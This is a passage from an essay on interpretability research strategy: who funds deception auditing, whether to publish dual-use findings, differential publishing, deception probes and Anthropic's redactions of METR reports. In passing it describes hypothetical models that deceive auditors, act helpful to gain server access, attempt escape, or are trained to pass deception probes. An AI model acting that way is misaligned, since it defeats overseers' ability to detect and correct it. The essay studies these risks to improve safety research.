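The chance that someone else would do the work also varies a great deal within the field. Suppose a company would fill 90% of posts in misuse monitoring anyway, but only 20% of posts in auditing for deception. If an extra person's work were otherwise equally valuable in both, a newcomer would add on average 10% of that value in the first and 80% in the second, eight times as much. Commercial interest in interpretability would then be a reason to change projects, but not necessarily to leave the field.

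Staffing figures partly support this. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 people work on detecting lies and deception and 20 to 40 on extracting information that a model contains but doesn't output. Together they make up less than a tenth of its estimate for all interpretability research. Other researchers may contribute indirectly, since better ways of interpreting a network could improve every audit, but few work directly on the problem that customers are least likely to notice.

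A few companies do pay for a little auditing work as well as debugging. Arb Research names Anthropic and DeepMind among the funders of lie and deception detectors, alongside the UK's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). At all five of the large Western companies in the review, safety staff made up less than 5% of the workforce. Anthropic and DeepMind also have the strongest records in interpretability, so a company without safety-motivated staff might not fund detectors as they do.

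Public and charitable funders can pay for research that companies have no reason to fund. For example, Open Philanthropy's 2025 list of research to fund included estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals. A company may never lose a customer over a fault that appears once in ten million conversations, but the fault would matter enormously if it were an attempt by the model to escape.

### Would commercial teams be careful enough?

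Even if a company would fund the same project, it might do the work less well. It is unusually easy to believe something false in interpretability research, because several explanations can often fit one result. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda gives the example of a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked for directions to the tower, the edited model gave a route to Rome, so the researchers seemed to have replaced one fact with another.

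Later work found that the edit had mostly overridden the old fact with a much stronger signal. If a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome". The model probably still stored the original fact that the tower is in Paris.

It is easy to overlook whether an edit to a product's model removed the old knowledge or only suppressed it, because a customer who asks about the edited fact sees the new answer either way. The difference matters for safety if the edit is meant to remove knowledge of how to build a biological weapon, because someone with full control of the model can undo suppression much more easily than they can restore knowledge that is gone. To check for suppression, a commercial team would have to look for a fault that its customers hadn't complained about and that would make its product look worse.

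Researchers without a product to sell make such mistakes too. Nanda's paper on how small networks learn certain mathematical operations took two further papers to correct, and he told Wiblin that he thinks he believes the third but isn't entirely sure. It helped that other people checked the work and published what they found. Companies can do this too. Nanda's team at Google used 20 petabytes of storage, and about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3, to make sparse autoencoders for a single family of models, and then publicly reported that the technique had been disappointing.

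It would have been much harder for a company that sold sparse autoencoders to announce that. Nanda says he wants decision-makers to believe his team when it reports something frightening, so it also has to tell them when an alarming result turns out to be harmless. His team reported, for example, that a model that seemed to resist being shut down was only confused, and a sales team has less use for the reputation that such reports build.

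Safety-motivated researchers have biases too. Someone who has spent five years on a method in the hope of preventing a catastrophe will want it to work, and may be slower to give it up than an engineer who only wants the cheapest tool. Customers who can check the results can also impose discipline.

Greenblatt thinks that a fair number of people who joined AI companies to reduce extreme risks end up following commercial incentives. Some do so knowingly, because commercially useful work gets more support or they want a company they trust to succeed. Others gradually come to overestimate how much a research direction helps with safety. A researcher who takes an interpretability job to keep the work honest may therefore add very little after a few years, unless they remain willing to report that the method doesn't work.

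## Which interpretability work should be done, and which should be published?

Interpretability researchers have to choose which projects to work on and then decide who sees the results. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote about the second decision in 2023. He supports interpretability research and thinks it is some of the best safety work that many people can do in small steps. But he expects that if the field makes enough progress to matter, it will discover serious capability improvements before it makes AI safe.

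He therefore wants researchers to keep findings that could advance frontier AI inside a network spanning several organisations. Members would share freely and commit not to use the findings to make AI more capable. In his statement for *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, he said the commitment should last until humanity understands intelligence well enough to use the knowledge wisely.

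Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to such findings and that closing it early would hinder its growth. He also thought it was much more important for people doing direct capabilities research to keep their work private.

### Matching the audience to the risk

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post partly because of H3, the architecture inspired by induction heads. Chan recalls in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that people in AI safety had worried on Twitter about interpretability leading to a capabilities advance.

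The two favour publishing by default, because alignment is probably too hard for isolated groups to solve and authors take more care when they know others will read their work. But most people in machine learning care more about capabilities than alignment, and nobody can take an insight back once it is on the internet.

Hobbhahn and Chan propose differential publishing, which means sharing riskier work with a smaller audience. They think most of the direct safety benefit comes from a fairly small community working on similar problems. The benefit therefore levels off as the audience grows, while the harm may keep rising. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

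| Audience | Safety benefit | Harm from a new probe | Harm from an architectural insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted circle | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Readers of an alignment forum | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Readers of a public preprint | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| A major conference | 10 | 1 | 14 |

Presenting the probe at a conference has the highest net benefit, at 9. The best option for the architectural insight is to show it only to the trusted circle, for a net benefit of 5, because presenting it at a conference would bring a net harm of 4. In practice, the audiences are harder to separate. For example, Nanda's work on grokking reached many academics after his Twitter thread about it went viral.

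Hobbhahn and Chan think a few publishing decisions account for most of the impact. Suppose 990 of 1,000 papers do one unit of harm each and the other ten do 1,000 units each. Withholding just five of those ten prevents about 45% of all the harm. But if the reviewers who catch those five also wrongly flag 5% of the ordinary papers, they will withhold about 50 of those as well. The ten dangerous papers may also be among the most useful for safety, since the benefits of research are spread as unevenly as the harms.

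### The advice they collected

The researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted disagreed widely. Ngo thought publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work was straightforwardly good. He considered worries about publication a low priority, and suspected that they came more from moral rules about what researchers may do than from estimates of harm.

Casper doubted that mechanistic interpretability was the right category to ask about, because other basic research on neural networks raises the same problem. He thought people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, and that anyone who does it should have no financial stake in the results.

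Bushnaq wanted the field to prepare for discoveries that are crucial for alignment but could also help build a superintelligence. Researchers would need a way to work together on such discoveries without spreading them. He suggested vetting and non-disclosure agreements, or at least promises that rely on honour. He feared that researchers would otherwise lose valuable time near the end setting these up.

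Nanda cared more about which research people do than about where they publish it, because most research that would be harmful to publish is probably not worth doing. He hoped researchers would admire real understanding of models, and said he would be sad if pushing hard to make models better became the way to gain status. He also wanted the field to be large, which meant including academics excited about capabilities, so he considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard. He did think it was worth checking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding.

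Casper and Nanda's advice has an advantage over any rule about publishing, because a finding that was never made can't leak. But it requires researchers to predict what a project will lead to. One commenter doubted that they can, arguing that alignment and capabilities belong to one "tech tree", much as quantum mechanics doesn't divide into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. Governments do restrict weapon designs far more tightly than basic nuclear physics, though, so people can sometimes draw a useful line even when the underlying theory serves both purposes.

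### Tests for choosing a project

Nicholas Kross, another writer on AI risk, proposed in 2023 that researchers judge a project by whether it increases human control over AI. By his rules of thumb, a project is dangerous if it makes powerful models easier to train, or if it shows a model's thoughts more clearly without providing a reliable way to change them. It is less dangerous if it helps people steer a model, or makes a model safer but somewhat less powerful.

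The rule about clearer pictures is too strict. Even if an audit exposes deception without offering a way to remove it, a company can still refuse to release the model, which is also a form of human control. The rule about steering may be too lenient, because companies can steer models towards better performance as well as better behaviour. Nanda expected that using interpretability to guide RLHF would easily improve both capabilities and alignment.

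*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, offers two more tests. Mckernon and Shovelain think working out an AI's values is much safer than working out its plans, because developers can use knowledge of its plans to make it a better planner. They also think making AI intelligible to people is much safer than making it intelligible to other AIs, since an AI that understands itself can improve itself more easily.

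Values and plans are hard to separate in practice. If a model is helpful today only as part of a plan to get access to a server tomorrow, an auditor who ignores the plan will see nothing wrong with the model's values. The test works better for research that improves planning in general than for investigating one suspicious model.

It has also become harder to separate interpretability work done by people from work done by AIs. In 2023 the main example of AIs doing this work was GPT-4 explaining single neurons in the much older GPT-2. Language models now label features and carry out whole audits, often so that people can read the results. It may therefore be more useful to ask who decides what to do with an explanation than who produces it.

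The table applies these tests to three kinds of project.

| Test | Deception probe | Study of how architectures store information | System that interprets and improves models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it increase human control? | Yes, if people act on its warnings | Only indirectly | Only while people choose the changes |
| Does it reveal values or plans? | Signs of either | Neither | Possibly both |
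| Who gains the understanding? | People, though not much | People | AIs first, then perhaps people |
| What could go wrong after publication? | Developers train models to pass it | Others build more efficient models | AI improves AI faster |

### A deception probe

The probe looks safest by most of these tests, and Hobbhahn and Chan also think detection carries less risk than foundational insights. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* doesn't count a probe as interpretability if people use it only as a black-box classifier, because that doesn't require understanding the model.

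The main danger of publishing a probe is that developers will train models to pass it, which Hobbhahn and Chan compare to leaking exam questions. Future models might also read about the probe online. Researchers can reduce these risks by publishing the method and its error rates but withholding some trained probes and test cases. An outside evaluator could keep these, so that a company couldn't keep adjusting its model until the model passed.

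### A study of how architectures store information

The second kind of project might explain superposition. Nanda called this one of the biggest open problems in the field and said solving it would be well worth the capability side effects. Hobbhahn and Chan imagined a breakthrough that made language models much easier to interpret and also cut their computing costs tenfold. They thought a fundamental insight into transformers was more likely to have this effect than a better way of decoding features.

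*Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* distinguishes small improvements to existing designs from the discovery of new ones. Its author guesses that interpretability tools are mostly too slow to help with the everyday trial and error of adjusting a model. The author worries more that a result could show other researchers that interpretability is a rich source of capability gains and lead many of them to look there.

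Some people would welcome progress of this kind, because models built on understanding might be easier to interpret than models built by trial and error. Hobbhahn and Chan think this is possible but expect others to modify the new designs by trial and error and lose much of the benefit. James Payor commented on their post that people who understand a system's components may still not understand the system built from them.

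Standards within the field may also encourage riskier projects. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible, including decisions that improve performance as well as safety. Orgad, Barez and colleagues hope interpretability will save labour and computing power in the search for new architectures. They acknowledge that Soares and Convergence Analysis regard performance gains as a dual-use problem, but prefer the broader standard. Potts also wants methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement.

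If reviewers adopt this standard, they will reward some of the results that Soares wants to keep private. Safety researchers can still use part of it. Orgad and colleagues ask for comparisons with simple alternatives such as prompting, which the auditing experiments showed are badly needed. Safety researchers could make the same comparisons but count only improvements in safety. They can probably publish a study that explains how an existing network stores information. If a study points to a specific change that would make the next network cheaper to train, they should share it with the trusted circle first.

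### A system that interprets and improves models

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that would let experts in other fields question a model, get explanations in terms they understand, and order specific corrections. The experts wouldn't need to know how AI works internally, and the system would predict each correction's side effects.

This passes Kross's test, because people decide what to change. But an engineer could replace the expert's judgement with a benchmark score, and the system would then search for changes that made the model more capable. People may also lose control because the system is fast. If it proposed 1,000 corrections a day and an expert needed two minutes to check each one, checking a day's corrections would take about 33 hours.

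AI already helps improve AI. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also judged that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. A tool that explained models to AI researchers might help remove that limit.

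The case for secrecy is strongest for software that finds and makes improvements on its own. Researchers could publish the faults it finds, and evidence of how often its explanations are right, without releasing the software.

### What secrecy costs

Publishing interpretability work lets outsiders correct it. Nanda's paper on small networks needed two later corrections, and its errors might have lasted much longer if it had stayed private. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought people underestimate the value of publishing because they expect a single clean insight to solve interpretability. If progress instead comes from many small improvements to shared tools, the field needs many people to use those tools and report problems.

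Secrecy would also keep academics away, because they need publications for their careers and blog posts usually don't count. One commenter, who taught at the University of Melbourne, thought some colleagues who publish capabilities work could be persuaded to switch to interpretability. These colleagues would probably choose dual-use topics, but the commenter thought even that would be an improvement. Another commenter called prestige from capabilities researchers a "poisoned well", because they will give the most prestige to work that helps them.

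Both sides point out that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. One side concludes that publication mostly helps capabilities, and the other that it speeds up interpretability by a much larger proportion. Suppose a paper saves each of 500 interpretability researchers two weeks and each of 50,000 capabilities researchers one hour. The capabilities researchers save more time in total (50,000 hours against 40,000), but each interpretability researcher saves about 4% of a year's work, while each capabilities researcher saves only 0.05%. The second side is probably right about ordinary papers, though an idea that made every training run 5% cheaper would change the answer.

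A general rule of caution may hurt newcomers most. A commenter on *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* wanted researchers to keep findings private by default and publish only after careful thought. The post's author wasn't confident that this would do more good than harm. Nanda says people starting out without a mentor often worry far too much about causing harm, even though their first project is unlikely to produce good research, let alone a real capabilities advance. Hobbhahn and Chan advise anyone with a specific concern to ask someone more senior.

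Publicizing a finding can do harm even when the finding can't be used to improve AI capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues describe how the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against AI regulation in 2023 by claiming that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. The claim was false, but it would be harder to refute if researchers had published only their successes and not their failures.

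### A closed network when companies hold the models

Even people who favour closed sharing have struggled to explain how it would work. Payor admitted that he mostly meant keeping results within one research group, because he had no better idea. He imagined a website where authors choose who may read their work, perhaps with a legal agreement not to use it for capabilities work without permission.

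A larger network would help more people but be more likely to leak. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking a finding in a given year, a group of ten has an 18% chance of at least one leak, and a group of fifty has a 64% chance. Mckernon and Shovelain compare powerful insights to the smallpox samples that a few very secure laboratories keep for research, though they call the analogy imperfect. Unlike those samples, insights go with a researcher who changes jobs.

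Companies also control access to the strongest models. Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, as Orgad and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't use them on the closed models that cause the most concern. A network without company staff would lack the people with the best access. If company staff joined, they might have to keep findings from their own employers, which their contracts would probably forbid. Many would also fail Casper's condition, because they own shares in their companies.

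In 2023, commenters disagreed about how much pressure Anthropic's interpretability team was under. One believed the team was almost free to choose its research. Another thought its members would naturally want to do work that excited their colleagues, many of whom cared most about capabilities. Both could be right, since people who choose their own projects may still want their colleagues' approval.

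Soares's network therefore looks most realistic for independent researchers who study open-weight models. Those models trail the best closed ones, but research on them can still produce findings worth withholding. Within a company, the nearest equivalent would be a rule letting the interpretability team withhold findings from the staff who train models. The company's leaders would have to enforce that rule against their own commercial interest.

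### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic recently withheld information for a reason much like Soares's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive internal data, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

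Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and has them report their reasoning. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose how much they relied on redacted evidence.

This arrangement could reduce one drawback of secrecy in interpretability, because an outside group could test whether a company's method detects deception and publish the error rate without revealing how the method works. But it would not do what Soares wants, because Anthropic can still use the redacted information. If a finding makes training 20% cheaper, keeping it secret denies rivals the saving but does not slow the company that made the finding. The redactions also protect Anthropic's competitive position, so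 outsiders can't tell how much it would have withheld for safety alone.

Withholding evidence can also leave the public with the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

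In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report would not have been released otherwise. He also thinks Congress should subpoena the full version from Anthropic. Lawmakers could then read the evidence without handing it to rival companies, and Anthropic would no longer have the final say over who sees it.

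### Basic research with a use in mind

Most of these rules tell researchers what to avoid, but *Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, discusses what they should do. It addresses the dispute between pragmatic researchers, such as Nanda's team, and ambitious ones who want new tools and theories. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats how to divide resources among such approaches as an open, non-technical question.

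The position paper recommends research that is both basic and applied, following Donald Stokes, who wrote about the relation between the two. Researchers would start from a practical problem but try to understand the phenomenon behind it deeply. The hope is to find solutions that work in new situations, and to know when they will fail.

For a deception probe, this would mean finding out why it catches some lies and misses others. A company might learn that its probe catches a model only when the model is explicitly thinking about lying. It might not learn this from a higher benchmark score or a general theory of neural networks.

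The recommendation to do use-inspired basic research fits less well with the earlier advice on reducing capability risk. Mckernon and Shovelain think narrow findings are safer because they are unlikely to apply elsewhere, but use-inspired basic research aims for findings that apply widely. The more it succeeds, the more often researchers will have to decide whether to publish a powerful finding. Choosing the right problem makes that decision easier. A general account of how models represent deception would mostly help people detect it in other models, while a general account of how models store information could help people build more capable ones.
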